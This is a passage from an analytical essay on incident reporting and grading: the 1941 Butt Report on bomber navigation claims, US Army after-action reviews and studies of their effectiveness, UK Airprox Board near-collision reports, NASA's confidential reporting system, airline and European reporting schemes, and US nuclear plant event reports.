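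Moonlight helped a great deal, but even under a full moon most of the claims were wrong. The French ports were closer than Germany and lay on the coast, which is easier to recognise at night than countryside. In the Ruhr, industrial haze hid the ground and the defences were strong.

All these shares leave out the crews who did not claim to have attacked. Over the period Butt studied, Webster and Frankland report, the command sent out 6,103 aircraft, of which 4,065 claimed an attack. The share of all aircraft sent that came within five miles was therefore:

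(4,065 / 6,103) × 1/3 ≈ 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 0.22

That is between a fifth and a quarter of the aircraft sent. Webster and Frankland put the number at about 1,200, which is a fifth of those sent and 30 per cent of those that claimed an attack, so "one in three" was rounded up. For the Ruhr, the same calculation gives 0.67 × 0.10, or about seven in every hundred aircraft sent.

The two denominators are easy to confuse. War History Online applies the one-in-five figure to crews who reported success, but it applies to all aircraft sent. An intelligence officer deciding whether to believe a crew needs the rate among crews who reported success, while a planner deciding how many aircraft to send needs the rate among all aircraft sent.

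Crews seem to have been willing to admit failure, so they were probably not inventing their successes. The difference between the totals is 2,038 aircraft whose crews did not claim, over the two months, to have attacked the target. Some of these aircraft never came back, but many of the other crews must have told an intelligence officer that they had failed.

### Objections from Bomber Command

Butt listed several weaknesses himself. An aircraft that banked as the camera fired would photograph ground off to one side. Some summaries were incomplete, and nobody could place some of the photographs on a map. Nearly half of the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing. He kept these because comparing each one with the navigator's calculated position at the time it was taken still tested the navigation, though not the attack.

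Air Vice-Marshal Carr, who had taken over the Whitley group, argued that a crew might have attacked its target without bringing back a photograph of it. This would be a good objection if Butt had required a photograph of the target itself, but he accepted any photograph taken within five miles of it.

Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, did not believe that so few aircraft could have caused the damage "which is known to have been achieved". If that knowledge came partly from crews' reports, his argument was circular. His own estimate in October 1940 had not been much more optimistic than the Butt Report's. He thought that one aircraft in three attacked its main target on short trips, and one in five on long ones.

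Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, the command's senior staff officer, made the most specific criticism. He wrote that the weather in June and July had been unusually bad, that a tenth of the flights was too small a sample, and that squadron commanders tended to give the cameras to the crews they trusted least.

Bad weather may have lowered the results, but it cannot explain why crews who missed thought they had succeeded. The sample was large enough. If Butt had drawn 500 flights at random, his figure of one in three would probably have been within about four percentage points of the truth. Crews on the same raid shared the same wind and cloud, so the real margin was wider, but not wide enough to account for the gap between his figure and the crews' claims.

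A biased choice of crews would matter more, because a larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias. Suppose that Saundby was right, and that crews without cameras were twice as likely to find the target. With a tenth of the crews at one in three and the rest at two in three, the overall share would be:

0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.63

More than a third of the claims would still be wrong by over five miles, as would about four in five of those for the Ruhr. It is also doubtful that the bias made Butt's figures understate the crews' accuracy. Harris later said that squadron commanders gave the cameras to their best crews, in which case the figures overstated it.

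Nobody in authority insisted on exact numbers before acting. Cherwell told Churchill that the figures, "however inaccurate", were striking enough to show how badly navigation needed to improve. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, thought they might be far from accurate but agreed with Cherwell.

### Cameras, navigation and larger targets

The air force had neglected cameras for years. In January 1941 Bomber Command had only 22 of the 168 night cameras it should have had. At the end of August, less than two weeks after receiving Butt's report, Bomber Command agreed to take as many of a simplified model as the Air Ministry could supply.

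Crews disliked the cameras. In September the headquarters of 5 Group, which flew Hampdens, objected to using photographs to check navigation. It had worked hard to persuade its men that the camera was there to record damage, and feared that they would go back to seeing it as "the official spy". Bomber Command overruled the group three days later and decided that the first purpose of night photography was to confirm the aircraft's position at the time of attack. The crews' suspicion was reasonable, since the camera now checked their own work, but the command needed to know where its aircraft were going and could not learn this from the crews.

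Bomber Command kept asking crews for their reports. An expanded team of scientists, the Operational Research Section, took over the kind of analysis that Butt had done once. *Operational Research in Bomber Command*, the section's history, includes the forms on which it recorded crews' observations and the codes it used to put raid reports onto punched cards. By September 1942, according to the Bomber Command Museum Archives, the night raid reports contained maps of the aircraft's tracks and plots of their photographs, so a reader could compare the crews' testimony with the independent record.

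Better navigation took longer, and crews kept getting lost in the meantime. On 1 October 1941, when the targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, British aircraft were over 27 other towns, according to intelligence reports. The most promising device was Gee, a radio aid that Cherwell expected to bring a bomber within a couple of miles of any target up to 400 miles away. Its development was well advanced before Butt began, and it came into general use in the spring of 1942. The Pathfinder Force, whose crews found and marked targets for the others, followed in August. Webster and Frankland conclude that the Butt Report introduced hardly any new ideas but made existing ones urgent.

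The Butt Report's more accurate evidence also helped to make the bombing less discriminate, because the command chose targets that were harder to miss. It had already begun to bomb town centres on dark nights, and after the report it largely gave up trying to hit particular factories and railways at night. A plan of September 1941 proposed to destroy 43 German towns with a combined population of about 15 million.

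Photographs showed burnt-out houses fairly well but were less reliable evidence of damage to factories, because a factory could lose its roof and keep most of its machines. Webster and Frankland note that people who wanted to impress the war's leaders with such pictures did not always mention this limitation.

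## The US Army's after-action review, which gives no grade

The United States Army records what its soldiers do in large training exercises, then shows them the record and asks them to explain it in a discussion called an after-action review. The soldiers don't write an account, and nobody grades them. By contrast, British bomber crews disliked the cameras in their aircraft because other people used the pictures to check their reports, and a submarine captain could lose his command over a bad endorsement.

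Because it gives no grade, the after-action review is the main alternative to the paired report. Prendergast's model of yes men suggests that an organisation may have to give up grading to get honest answers, and the Army has more or less given it up in these discussions since the 1970s.

### The four steps

In a 1993 manual, the Army defined the after-action review as a professional discussion that lets soldiers "discover for themselves" what happened, why, and how to do better. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007), a study for the Army's research institute, reports that formal discussions of the method nearly always open with this definition. The people who run the reviews sometimes forget that soldiers are supposed to discover these things for themselves.

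At the Army's large training centres, an observer/controller leads the discussion. This officer or senior sergeant from the centre's staff follows the unit through its exercise, takes notes and watches for safety problems.

The discussion begins with the plan. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) has the leader present it, but Salter and Klein found that it worked better to have a low-ranking soldier describe the mission first. A platoon leader can be relied on to know the mission, but a driver may describe it differently, which suggests that the plan never reached him.

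Next, the soldiers reconstruct what happened, usually with the help of a map. Each of them saw only part of it, so they fill the gaps in one another's memories. The observer can also bring in soldiers from the opposing force to describe the battle from the enemy's side, although few observers do this for small units.

The soldiers then discuss why things happened and compare their performance with the Army's standards for the task. The observer should ask open questions, such as "How did that work?", and keep his opinions to himself. Finally, the soldiers decide what to keep doing, what to change and who will change it. The Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Salter and Klein did their research, tells its observers to spend a quarter of the time on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix it.

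One review in the study concerned a soldier who had fired his weapon by accident. The observer, who had to investigate, asked the unit what it had learned. The safety catch had been off, but the soldiers also mentioned that the man had very little training on that type of weapon. The platoon leader said he would make sure that everyone could handle every weapon in the platoon. A grader judging the soldier's conduct could easily have noted the safety catch and missed the lack of training.

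### Lasers at the National Training Center

Umpires used to score Army exercises by eye. An umpire could report only what he saw from where he stood, so the unit heard one man's partial view of its performance.

The Army developed the review alongside a better way to count casualties in mock battles. In the 1980s it introduced MILES (Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement Simulation), in which weapons fire harmless laser beams and detectors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits. At the National Training Center in the California desert, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force, the system counts casualties on both sides. Salter and Klein write that these counts, together with the observers' notes, made feedback more accurate and easier for units to accept.

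The lasers provide an independent record, as the bombers' cameras did. An observer/controller uses the casualty figures mainly to establish what happened quickly so that the soldiers can spend their time discussing why, rather than to catch anyone out. The lasers might show that a company lost six tanks in a valley, but someone in the company has to explain to the others that its commander went there because he had misunderstood a radio message.

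Soldiers can hold reviews without this equipment. According to *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, the Army introduced the method in the mid-1970s, and line officers took about a decade to accept it fully. The turning point was the Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers began reviewing their missions on their own initiative, in foxholes and around vehicles.

### Why the Army separates reviews from evaluations

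In its manuals, the Army repeatedly tells leaders that a review is neither an evaluation nor a critique. A critique gives only one person's view, and the Army believes that soldiers remember more when they work out the explanation themselves.

Candour is another argument for separation. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) cites research on staff appraisals showing that people who think a rating could lead to punishment tend to become defensive and share less information. Ratings are also typically less accurate when the raters know that managers will use them for administrative decisions. If the same is true of incident reports, putting a grade in someone's personnel file could make both the participant's account and the evaluator's grade less accurate.

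The separation is incomplete, however. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), which announced the current manual on reviews, calls the review "a primary tool in training evaluation". The U.S. Marine Corps goes further in its own training guide. After the discussion, the leader or evaluator sends the next higher commander a report with the evaluation results and any details that came out in the review, so a mistake that a marine admits in the discussion may reach that commander.

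Participants in a review can judge each other even without a grading form. *How organizations learn*, a study of post-flight reviews in an Israeli F-16 squadron, found that the reviews helped pilots correct errors but were also a means of social comparison and social control.

A review also leaves a less useful record than a paired report for anyone who wasn't there. Salter and Klein describe its result as a picture of "what the unit decides it needs to do better next time" more than an accurate picture of events. That suits a platoon that will fight again next week. In the soap factory, a review might teach the night shift to check which button they had pressed, but the engineer who could replace the buttons would have no account to read unless somebody wrote one.

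### Do reviews improve performance?

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 31 studies, which contained 46 separate samples of individuals or teams. They compared performance with a review against performance without one, and expressed the difference as an effect size:

d = (average score with a review − average score without one) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary, and dividing by it puts different tasks, such as flying a simulator and treating a patient, on one scale. The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average performer who had a review would do better than about 75 per cent of those who had none.

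Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25 per cent improvement, and Muñoz et al. (2022) repeat the figure. It seems to be a rise in rank, from better than 50 per cent of the comparison group to better than 75 per cent, and not a gain in raw performance, such as a tank crew hitting 25 per cent more targets after a review. The other percentages in the study fit the same conversion.

Three of the studies reported effects between 2.8 and 4.7, which seem very high for conversations that lasted 18 minutes on average. Without those studies, the overall effect falls to 0.54 and the remaining results vary much less. ACU, an Australian university that appraised the research for teachers of health care, gave this analysis only a modest rating because the original studies varied in quality and their results differed so much.

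A larger meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2020), *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a somewhat bigger average effect of 0.79. Keiser and Arthur counted several kinds of training outcome, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing.

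| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 31 | 61 |
| Average effect | 0.67 (0.54 without three outliers) | 0.79 |
| Matching the review to the individual or team | Helped | Helped |
| Recordings or other objective records | No clear difference | Helped |
| Outside leader | Seemed to help | Depended on the type of review; some of the best were self-led |
| Detailed structure | Seemed to help | Helped in the military, made little difference in health care |

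Matching means, for example, that a team reviews its work together and tries to improve as a team. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 1.20 when researchers also measured the team's performance, and 0.41 when they measured individuals. Most of that gap comes from the outliers, without which the first figure drops to 0.55. Their evidence for an outside leader is even weaker, because only two samples had no leader.

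The disagreement about recordings matters more for incident reports. Villado and Arthur (2013), in *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance*, had some teams review a complex task with objective records and others from memory. Both groups did better than teams with no review, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Keiser and Arthur's result is stronger evidence because it combines many studies. Even so, team members who have just done a task together and have no reason to lie about it can probably remember enough to learn from, though a grader who wasn't there still needs the record.

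### What the studies leave out

Most of the research is on simulated tasks, which participants performed in 40 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples. The six samples from real work showed an effect of 0.56, so reviews seem to help there too, but six is a small number. Many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random. The benefits may also fade, and Muñoz et al., who studied how trained skills decay, suggest that trainers add other measures to help people retain those skills.

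None of this shows that a review works better without a grade. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli left out performance appraisals and anything else meant mainly to judge people, so their average compares ungraded reviews with no review. They also measured later performance, which could improve a great deal even if a team's leader hid his worst mistake during the discussion.

A training centre could directly test the effect of grading by giving every platoon the same exercise and the same kind of review, but telling half the platoons beforehand that the observer's grade would go to their brigade commander. Researchers could then compare what the soldiers admitted with the laser records and video. Neither analysis reports such an experiment.

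### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested a different change with 98 soldiers from two companies of an elite Israeli army unit. The soldiers were learning to navigate on foot. Each soldier memorised a route and then had to find about five points along it as quickly as possible, without a map. After each exercise, he discussed it with one of his commanders for about 15 minutes.

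For one week the first company followed the unit's usual practice and discussed only what had gone wrong. The second company discussed both what had gone wrong and the decisions that had worked. Its soldiers improved faster, although the difference was barely statistically significant, and the two companies' average scores did not differ reliably.

Ellis and Davidi wanted to include soldiers who had no reviews, but the army refused. It also made them assign whole companies instead of individual soldiers, and the companies used the training area a week apart. The faster progress could therefore have come from better weather or better instructors. A statistical test that treats the soldiers as separate cases cannot rule that out.

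The idea is still a useful challenge to incident reporting. Before the change, soldiers in both companies explained their failures more fully than their successes, which suggests that people don't examine a good result very closely unless somebody asks them to. A soldier who reaches the right hilltop by luck has as much to learn as one who misses it, but a system that collects reports only when something goes wrong would have no report from him.

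These soldiers' commanders also graded every exercise, mostly on speed and the number of points found, and a soldier who failed the final test could be thrown out of the unit. The experiment shows that soldiers can learn from reviews while being graded, but it cannot show whether this threat made them less frank, because both companies faced it.

### Reviews that turn into lectures

The usual complaint about after-action reviews is that they become rituals in which the leader lectures and the junior soldiers keep quiet. Salter and Klein saw a lot of both in the 40 platoon and company reviews they studied, six in person and 34 on videotape.

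The observers knew the four steps, and some led excellent discussions, but many talked too much. One announced a discussion of how the unit had handled detainees and continued with it after learning that the unit had taken none. Another kept promoting his own pre-combat inspection checklist after the soldiers told him they already had one. Some gave soldiers long quotations to read aloud, and the soldiers stumbled over the unfamiliar words.

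Observers also tended to ask the group a question and then turn to the platoon leader or first sergeant for the answer. After a few minutes, the rest of the unit "more or less shut down". Earlier researchers had seen the same thing. In one set of tapes from the training centres, only a quarter of the reviews had high participation. In six taped reviews of command groups, the review leaders made 1,959 comments and asked 354 questions, and units participated most when the leader asked the most questions.

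This is good evidence that junior soldiers often say little, but it doesn't establish why. They may have been afraid to contradict a superior, bored by the slides, or cold. One unit fidgeted on half-sheltered bleachers in bad weather while its observer kept to his usual pace. Salter and Klein did not choose the tapes, and they describe the faults without counting them, so their study doesn't show how common each fault was.

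They blame the observers' technique for the silence and think training can fix it. The best observers waited through a silence until somebody spoke, and asked the lowest-ranking soldiers for their views first. Drivers and gunners found the first few comments difficult, but they all had something to suggest, and the platoon leader then responded to them. Several poor reviews improved this way near the end. Keiser and Arthur found that teams can run effective reviews themselves, which also suggests that an observer who talks too much could do less.

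Speaking first helps a private who would otherwise just repeat his sergeant, but it doesn't make it easier to say that the sergeant got lost, because the sergeant is sitting next to him and will still be in charge of him tomorrow. A confidential written account might be easier, although in a platoon of a few dozen people the sergeant could probably guess who wrote it.

Salter and Klein also drew up a form for grading the observers, who had no standard feedback on their own work. It has 23 items, each scored from 1 to 9. For participation, an observer scores near the bottom for picking all the speakers in advance and near the top for encouraging every soldier to voice concerns. They gave the form to the training centre, but at the time of their report nobody had decided how to use it.

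## Near-collision reports and confidential reports in civil aviation

Soldiers in an after-action review can speak fairly freely because nobody grades them, but their discussion leaves little for an outsider to read. Civil aviation has sought frank accounts that outsiders can use. In Britain, a board publishes a grade for each near-collision without naming anyone involved. In the United States, NASA removes the names from pilots' reports and gives no grade.

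In Britain, the civil and military aviation regulators jointly run the UK Airprox Board. Its *UKAB factsheet* defines an airprox (short for "aircraft proximity") as a situation in which a pilot or controller believes that the distance between aircraft, and their positions and speeds, may have compromised their safety. There is no distance threshold, so one pilot's or controller's opinion is enough to open a case.

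### Two light aircraft at Kemble

On 1 July 2025 a Cessna 172 took off to the west from Kemble, an airfield in Gloucestershire, just as a Piper PA-28 arrived from the north. The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Report No 2025129* begins with an account from each aircraft, which the Board's staff have put into the third person.

Soon after take-off, the Cessna pilot saw the Piper about to cross from right to left and lowered the nose to stay beneath it. The pilot estimated that the Piper passed 200 feet above and 200 metres ahead, and rated the risk of collision as medium.

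The Piper carried an instructor and a qualified pilot who was learning to fly that type. Neither of them saw the Cessna. Much of the instructor's account is a list of the instructor's own mistakes. The other pilot, who was flying, had asked the instructor to take over the radio, a sign of overload that the instructor missed. The pilot then left an altimeter on the wrong setting, and the instructor didn't check it. When the instructor noticed how low they were and ordered a climb, the pilot added power too slowly, and the instructor wrote that taking the controls would have been the right response.

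An altimeter measures air pressure, and a pilot can set it to show height above sea level or above the runway. The two settings that day were 17 hectopascals apart, and near the ground one hectopascal corresponds to about 27 feet:

17 × 27 ≈ 460 feet

With its altimeter set to sea level and reading 1,000 feet, the Piper was therefore only about 540 feet above the runway. Other pilots at Kemble would have expected it to be 1,000 feet up.

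The third account came from Kemble's flight information officer, who advises pilots by radio but, unlike an air traffic controller, does not control aircraft in the air. The officer rated the severity as high.

Investigators from the Civil Aviation Authority then checked the radio recording and the radar. In the recording, the instructor correctly read back the runway pressure setting, but nobody then put it into the altimeter. The instructor also reported being overhead the airfield when the Piper was half a nautical mile to one side, and seconds later it was already crossing the departure path. Both aircraft were too low for radar at the crucial moment, so the Board's staff used GPS tracks supplied by the two pilots. These put the Piper 285 feet above the Cessna and a quarter of a nautical mile (about 460 metres) away, more than twice the horizontal distance the Cessna pilot had estimated.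 Evidence from the pilots' own equipment is less independent than radar, but the two pilots would have had to alter their tracks consistently to mislead anyone.

### From the discussion to the grade

The Board reviewed each person's actions in turn. Its members concluded that the Piper's crew had joined the circuit (the standard pattern around an airfield) incorrectly, announced the wrong position, flown too low, and been too busy to see the Cessna. They also thought the instructor should probably have intervened sooner.

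The Board judged the information officer less harshly. It found that the officer had noticed the conflict late, but had "successfully captured the situation" by telling the Piper that it was very low and that another aircraft was climbing. This was generous, given the times in the report. The aircraft were closest at 13:43:57, and the officer gave the warning at 13:44:05. If the clocks agreed, the warning came eight seconds after the closest point, too late to keep the aircraft apart.

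Members next assessed the safety barriers, meaning the defences that should stop two aircraft from colliding. The Board recognises nine, four on the ground and five in the air. For each one, members ask whether it was available, whether people used it, and how well it worked. They found four barriers ineffective at Kemble:

- the information officer's awareness of the conflict;
- the Piper crew's compliance with procedures;
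- the Piper crew's planning and execution;
- the two crews' awareness of each other before the encounter.

Neither aircraft carried a collision-warning device. The remaining defence was for somebody to look out of the window, and the Cessna pilot did.

Finally, the Board chose one of five grades. According to the UK Airprox Board's *Airprox contributory factors*, the first four are international and the fifth, E, is a British addition.

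| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Serious risk of collision |
| B | Safety compromised, but less seriously than in A |
| C | No risk of collision |
| D | Too little evidence to decide, or evidence that conflicts |
| E | Normal safety standards applied |

The UK Airprox Board's *UKAB guidelines on factors and risk* (2019) sums up grade A as "providence". The pilots either did not know about the other aircraft or could not act usefully in time, and luck played a large part in keeping the aircraft apart.

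Kemble received a C. The Board explained that the Cessna pilot had averted "the risk of collision that had existed", which is hard to reconcile with a grade that means there was no risk. Someone who read only the grade would think the incident was less serious than the Board believed.

This grade measures severity in a narrow sense. Members consider only what happened, not what might have happened or how much harm a collision would have done, so two gliders and two full airliners that pass each other in the same way receive the same letter. If the Cessna pilot had been looking at the instruments, the Piper crew's identical mistakes might have received a B or an A. The barrier assessment partly makes up for this by recording that four defences failed even though the flight ended safely.

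The Board gives no separate grade for accuracy, but each report lists what the pilots reported beside what the instruments recorded. In the UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Report No 2026003*, for example, the pilot of a light aircraft that met an American F-15 fighter near Peterborough gave an altitude of about 2,600 feet, while the recorded altitude was 3,200 feet. Some differences remain unexplained. At Kemble, the airfield estimated that the Piper was 600 feet above the ground, but the recorded altitude of 880 feet above sea level put it only about 420 feet above the runway. Someone would have had to resolve this difference to give an accuracy grade.

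There is no conduct grade either, though the instructor could hardly miss the Board's opinion of the flying.

### Who sees the reports and how many there are

The UK Airprox Board's members are volunteers with experience as civil or military pilots and controllers, and they meet about once a month. They do not apportion blame or liability. The Board explained in an older annual report that it leaves out the names of people and companies to encourage open and honest reporting. The staff also remove call signs, but they keep the date, time, airfield, and aircraft type and colours, so a regular at Kemble could probably identify the instructor in a blue and silver Piper that afternoon.

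The people involved receive the finished report, and anyone else can read it online. The UK Airprox Board's *Individual Airprox reports in 2025* lists files numbered up to 253, with four numbers missing. The Board explains that such gaps appear when a reporter withdraws a case, because it then stops processing the incident. The loss is small, but it shows that a reporter can prevent the Board from grading an embarrassing event.

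The UK Airprox Board's latest annual count, *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace*, covers 2024. The Board assessed 298 events. In 208 of them, both aircraft had pilots on board, and the Board graded 8 of these A and 67 B. The other 90 involved drones, balloons, model aircraft or unidentified objects, and the Board graded 45 of those A or B.

Adding up the UK Airprox Board's monthly summaries, from its *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on Wednesday 18th June 2025* (2025) to its *March 2026 summary sheet* (2026), gives a more recent total. This total covers nine meetings and leaves out most drone reports, which the Board lists separately.

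| Grade | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 11% |
| B | 49 | 27% |
| C | 84 | 47% |
| D | 2 | 1% |
| E | 26 | 14% |
| Total | 180 | 100% |

The share of A grades is well above the 4 per cent of 2024, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the combined share of A and B grades has hardly changed, at 38 per cent compared with 36. The close encounters may have become closer, or the members may have begun to draw the line between A and B in a different place. A second panel that graded the same files without seeing the first panel's grades could help to distinguish these explanations.

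### Drones that may not have been there

At Kemble the Board had three accounts, a radio recording and two GPS tracks. When an airline pilot reports a drone, the Board often has only one account of an object the crew saw for a second or two.

The UK Airprox Board covers most of these cases more briefly, each in one row of a table. In one case, the crew of an Airbus A319 reported a drone 100 feet away vertically and less than 100 metres horizontally. Investigators found nothing on radar, but the Board decided that the reported altitude or description was "sufficient to indicate that it could have been a drone". It used the same words about a yellow and black object near another airliner. The airport's drone detection unit had reported nothing, and the Board graded this second event A.

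These results don't prove the pilots wrong, since a small drone may not show up on radar. But the Board is in much the same position as the intelligence officers who interviewed bomber crews. It can judge whether a pilot's account is plausible, but its grade relies on distances that only the pilot has estimated.

The Board has reason to doubt those estimates. In 2024 it could fully assess 16 encounters with drones because it knew who was operating them. In 15 of these, the pilot of the other aircraft never saw the drone. In the other, the pilot's estimate of the distance differed so much from the drone operator's that the Board wondered whether anyone can judge such distances accurately. Yet half of all its cases involving drones and other objects were risk-bearing (graded A or B). The Board attributes this to brief encounters near airports, where crews have no time to turn away. The result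 would be the same if pilots misjudged distances or reported only the objects that looked close.

The best-documented mistake came from a police helicopter crew who reported a drone near RAF Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England. According to the UK Airprox Board's *Airprox 2024294*, the crew saw no normal aircraft lights, and their cameras picked none up. The Board compared flight data with military traffic logs and found that the object was an American F-15, according to The Aviationist's *UK Police Helicopter Reports Near Miss with U.S. F-15 from RAF Lakenheath* (2025). Lakenheath's controllers had not told the helicopter crew about the fighter.

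In an open letter, sUAS News' *Airprox Reality Check* (2025) argues that the Board's usual short procedure would have missed the F-15, and that more than 800 earlier drone reports might deserve the same scrutiny. The outlet serves the drone industry, which benefits if these reports are wrong, and one correction doesn't show how many others are needed. Scrutinizing the earlier reports is still a sound proposal. The Board could re-examine a random sample of them, or give a D to any case that rests on a single glimpse.

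### NASA's reports without grades

The best-known American reporting system grew out of a crash that a report might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner preparing to land at Dulles, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

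The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, opened a reporting programme the next year. Few people like to report their own mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licence, so in 1976 NASA, a research and space agency with no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System takes accounts from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and people who want similar rules for AI often cite it.

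NASA's analysts read each account and may call the author with questions. They then return the part of the form that carries the author's name, so that NASA keeps no record of who wrote it. They put many of the anonymous accounts in a public database and warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards. Nobody checks the account against radar or grades it. This removes any reason to flatter a grader, but readers of the database have only the author's account of what happened.

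Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations protects people who report to NASA by barring the FAA from using their reports, or anything it learns from them, in enforcement proceedings. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA might also learn of the same event from a controller or from radar. In Advisory Circular 00-46, it promises to waive the penalty in such a case if four conditions hold:

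- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found that the person broke its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA waives the fine or licence suspension but may still find that the pilot broke the rules. If it does, the pilot cannot get another waiver for five years.

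Under these terms, a pilot who reports a mistake ends up better off than one who stays silent and gets caught, as Levitt and Snyder's model recommends. The terms also reward a pilot who hears an angry controller, realises the FAA will find out, and writes to NASA that evening. That pilot has a strong incentive to describe the violation as inadvertent, but the database still gains an account it might not otherwise have had.

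### Airline programmes with three judges

NASA can publish a pilot's account, but it erases the pilot's name, so it cannot arrange more training for that pilot. American airlines use Aviation Safety Action Programs to arrange such training. An employee sends a report to the company, and a committee of three, with one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA, decides what to do with it.

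The committee decides whether to accept the report. It rejects reports that involve crime, alcohol, drugs, deliberate falsehood or an intentional disregard for safety. If it accepts the report, the FAA does not fine the employee or suspend their licence, and the committee may recommend extra training instead. An employee who refuses the training can lose the protection. The members try to decide unanimously, but if they can't agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides.

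Accepting or rejecting a report amounts to grading conduct on a two-point scale. The committee knows who the author is and can ask questions, so its judgement is better informed than that of anyone who reads NASA's anonymous database. Its judgement is also easier to distrust, because the union member is there to protect employees, the airline's member works for a company that may have caused the problem, and the third member works for the regulator. At American Airlines, the pilots' programme lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union disagreed about protection from discipline.

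### A letter and a number from Europe

The British protection in Article 16 began as part of EU Regulation 376/2014, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The regulation also requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed types of event within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Employers and authorities must also accept voluntary reports about anything else.

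A company must classify the risk in each report it sends on. The national authority reviews the classification, changes it if necessary, and then endorses it. The procedure resembles the one for American submarine reports, except that the company that employs the author proposes the first grade.

Since 2023 the authorities have used a common method, the European Risk Classification Scheme, which produces a letter and a number. The letter describes the most likely accident if the event had got worse, from A (no likely accident) through E, I, M and S to X (a catastrophe with a great many deaths). The number, from 0 to 9, depends on the barriers that still stood between the event and that accident. Stronger barriers count for more, and 0 means none remained.

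A European authority grading the Kemble encounter would first identify the likely accident, a collision between two light aircraft, and would probably give it an M, the letter for major accidents with a limited number of deaths. It would then count the remaining barriers. Most barriers had failed before the Cessna pilot looked out, so the number would be near the bottom of the scale, and the grade might be M1. Two large airliners in the same position would get X1. The UK Airprox Board would give both pairs a C.

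The European grade is more useful to an airline choosing which problem to fix first, because it takes account of the number of people at risk. But it also depends more on imagination, since the graders must decide which accident was most likely and which barriers would have held if events had continued. The Board's members judge what actually happened, which is already difficult.

### Counting what people choose to report

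Nobody can calculate how often aircraft nearly collide from the number of reports. In its annual report for 2024, the UK Airprox Board says that many events very probably go unreported. Reports rose by 10 per cent that year, which the Board thinks may partly reflect its outreach to pilots. The Board's list for 2025 ends at number 253, about 15 per cent below the 298 events it assessed for 2024, but this does not necessarily mean that flying became safer.

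The Board does not always heed its own warning. It states that there was a risk of collision in British airspace once every three days on average in 2024, a figure based on 120 risk-bearing reports that year. It should have said "at least once". The Board also credits the armed forces with reducing their risk, because military aircraft were involved in 37 per cent of risk-bearing encounters between piloted aircraft in 2015 and only 5 per cent in 2024. It may be right, but the percentages do not account for how many hours military pilots flew or how willing they were to report.

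Compulsory reporting helps only when somebody knows there is something to report. The two people in the Piper at Kemble would have flown home unaware of the Cessna if the information officer had not told them.

NASA answers this criticism by saying that its totals are minimums. If 500 pilots report the same confusing runway sign, it has confused at least several hundred pilots, and the airport can replace it without knowing the true rate. Radar data can supply rates for the events that radar detects. The accounts are more useful for explaining why things go wrong, and the Board's findings about causes are fairly stable. Year after year, it finds that pilots and controllers didn't know where the other aircraft was, or that pilots didn't announce that they were departing from the published procedure.

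### Pilots who deserve a penalty

The instructor at Kemble made several mistakes in a few minutes, but the next student will not find the instructor's name in the Board's report. Someone who thinks bad instructors should lose their licences might reasonably object to this anonymity.

Defenders of protection point out that it has limits. The American and European rules exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, and the FAA's waiver also excludes pilots who lack competence. An authority can usually act on evidence from other sources, such as a radar track or a complaint from another pilot. In the airline programmes, the committee can send a careless pilot back to the simulator, which may improve passengers' safety more than a fine would.

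The exclusions work less well when only the report's author knows what they were thinking. A pilot who descended early to save time and one who misread a chart may leave identical radar tracks, and both will write that they misread the chart. A regulator could try to catch the first pilot by threatening everyone who reports an early descent, but it would then lose reports from pilots like the second, who could have told it that the chart was misleading.

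## Nuclear plant event reports and the regulator's risk grades

A company that runs an American nuclear power plant has to describe its mishaps in public reports under its own name, whereas an American pilot can report a mistake to NASA without leaving a name on record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, then assesses the danger of the mishaps separately.

The NRC grades risk in two ways. In the Significance Determination Process, it rates a failing by the company with a colour, from green to red. In the Accident Sequence Precursor program, it estimates how close a plant came to a serious accident, whether or not the company was to blame.

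### What the company writes

The company's account is called a Licensee Event Report, because the company holds the plant's licence. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the company must send the report within 60 days of discovering the event. The rule covers actual trouble, such as a fire that threatens the plant's safety or a release of radioactivity above a set limit. It also covers near misses, including anything that could have stopped the plant from shutting down its reactor or cooling it afterwards.

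An engineer who has never visited the plant should be able to follow the narrative. The company must give the cause, if known, of each equipment failure or human error and describe any similar events at the same plant. It must also assess the safety consequences, list its planned repairs, and name someone the NRC can telephone. The NRC can demand more information in writing if the event is unusually complex.

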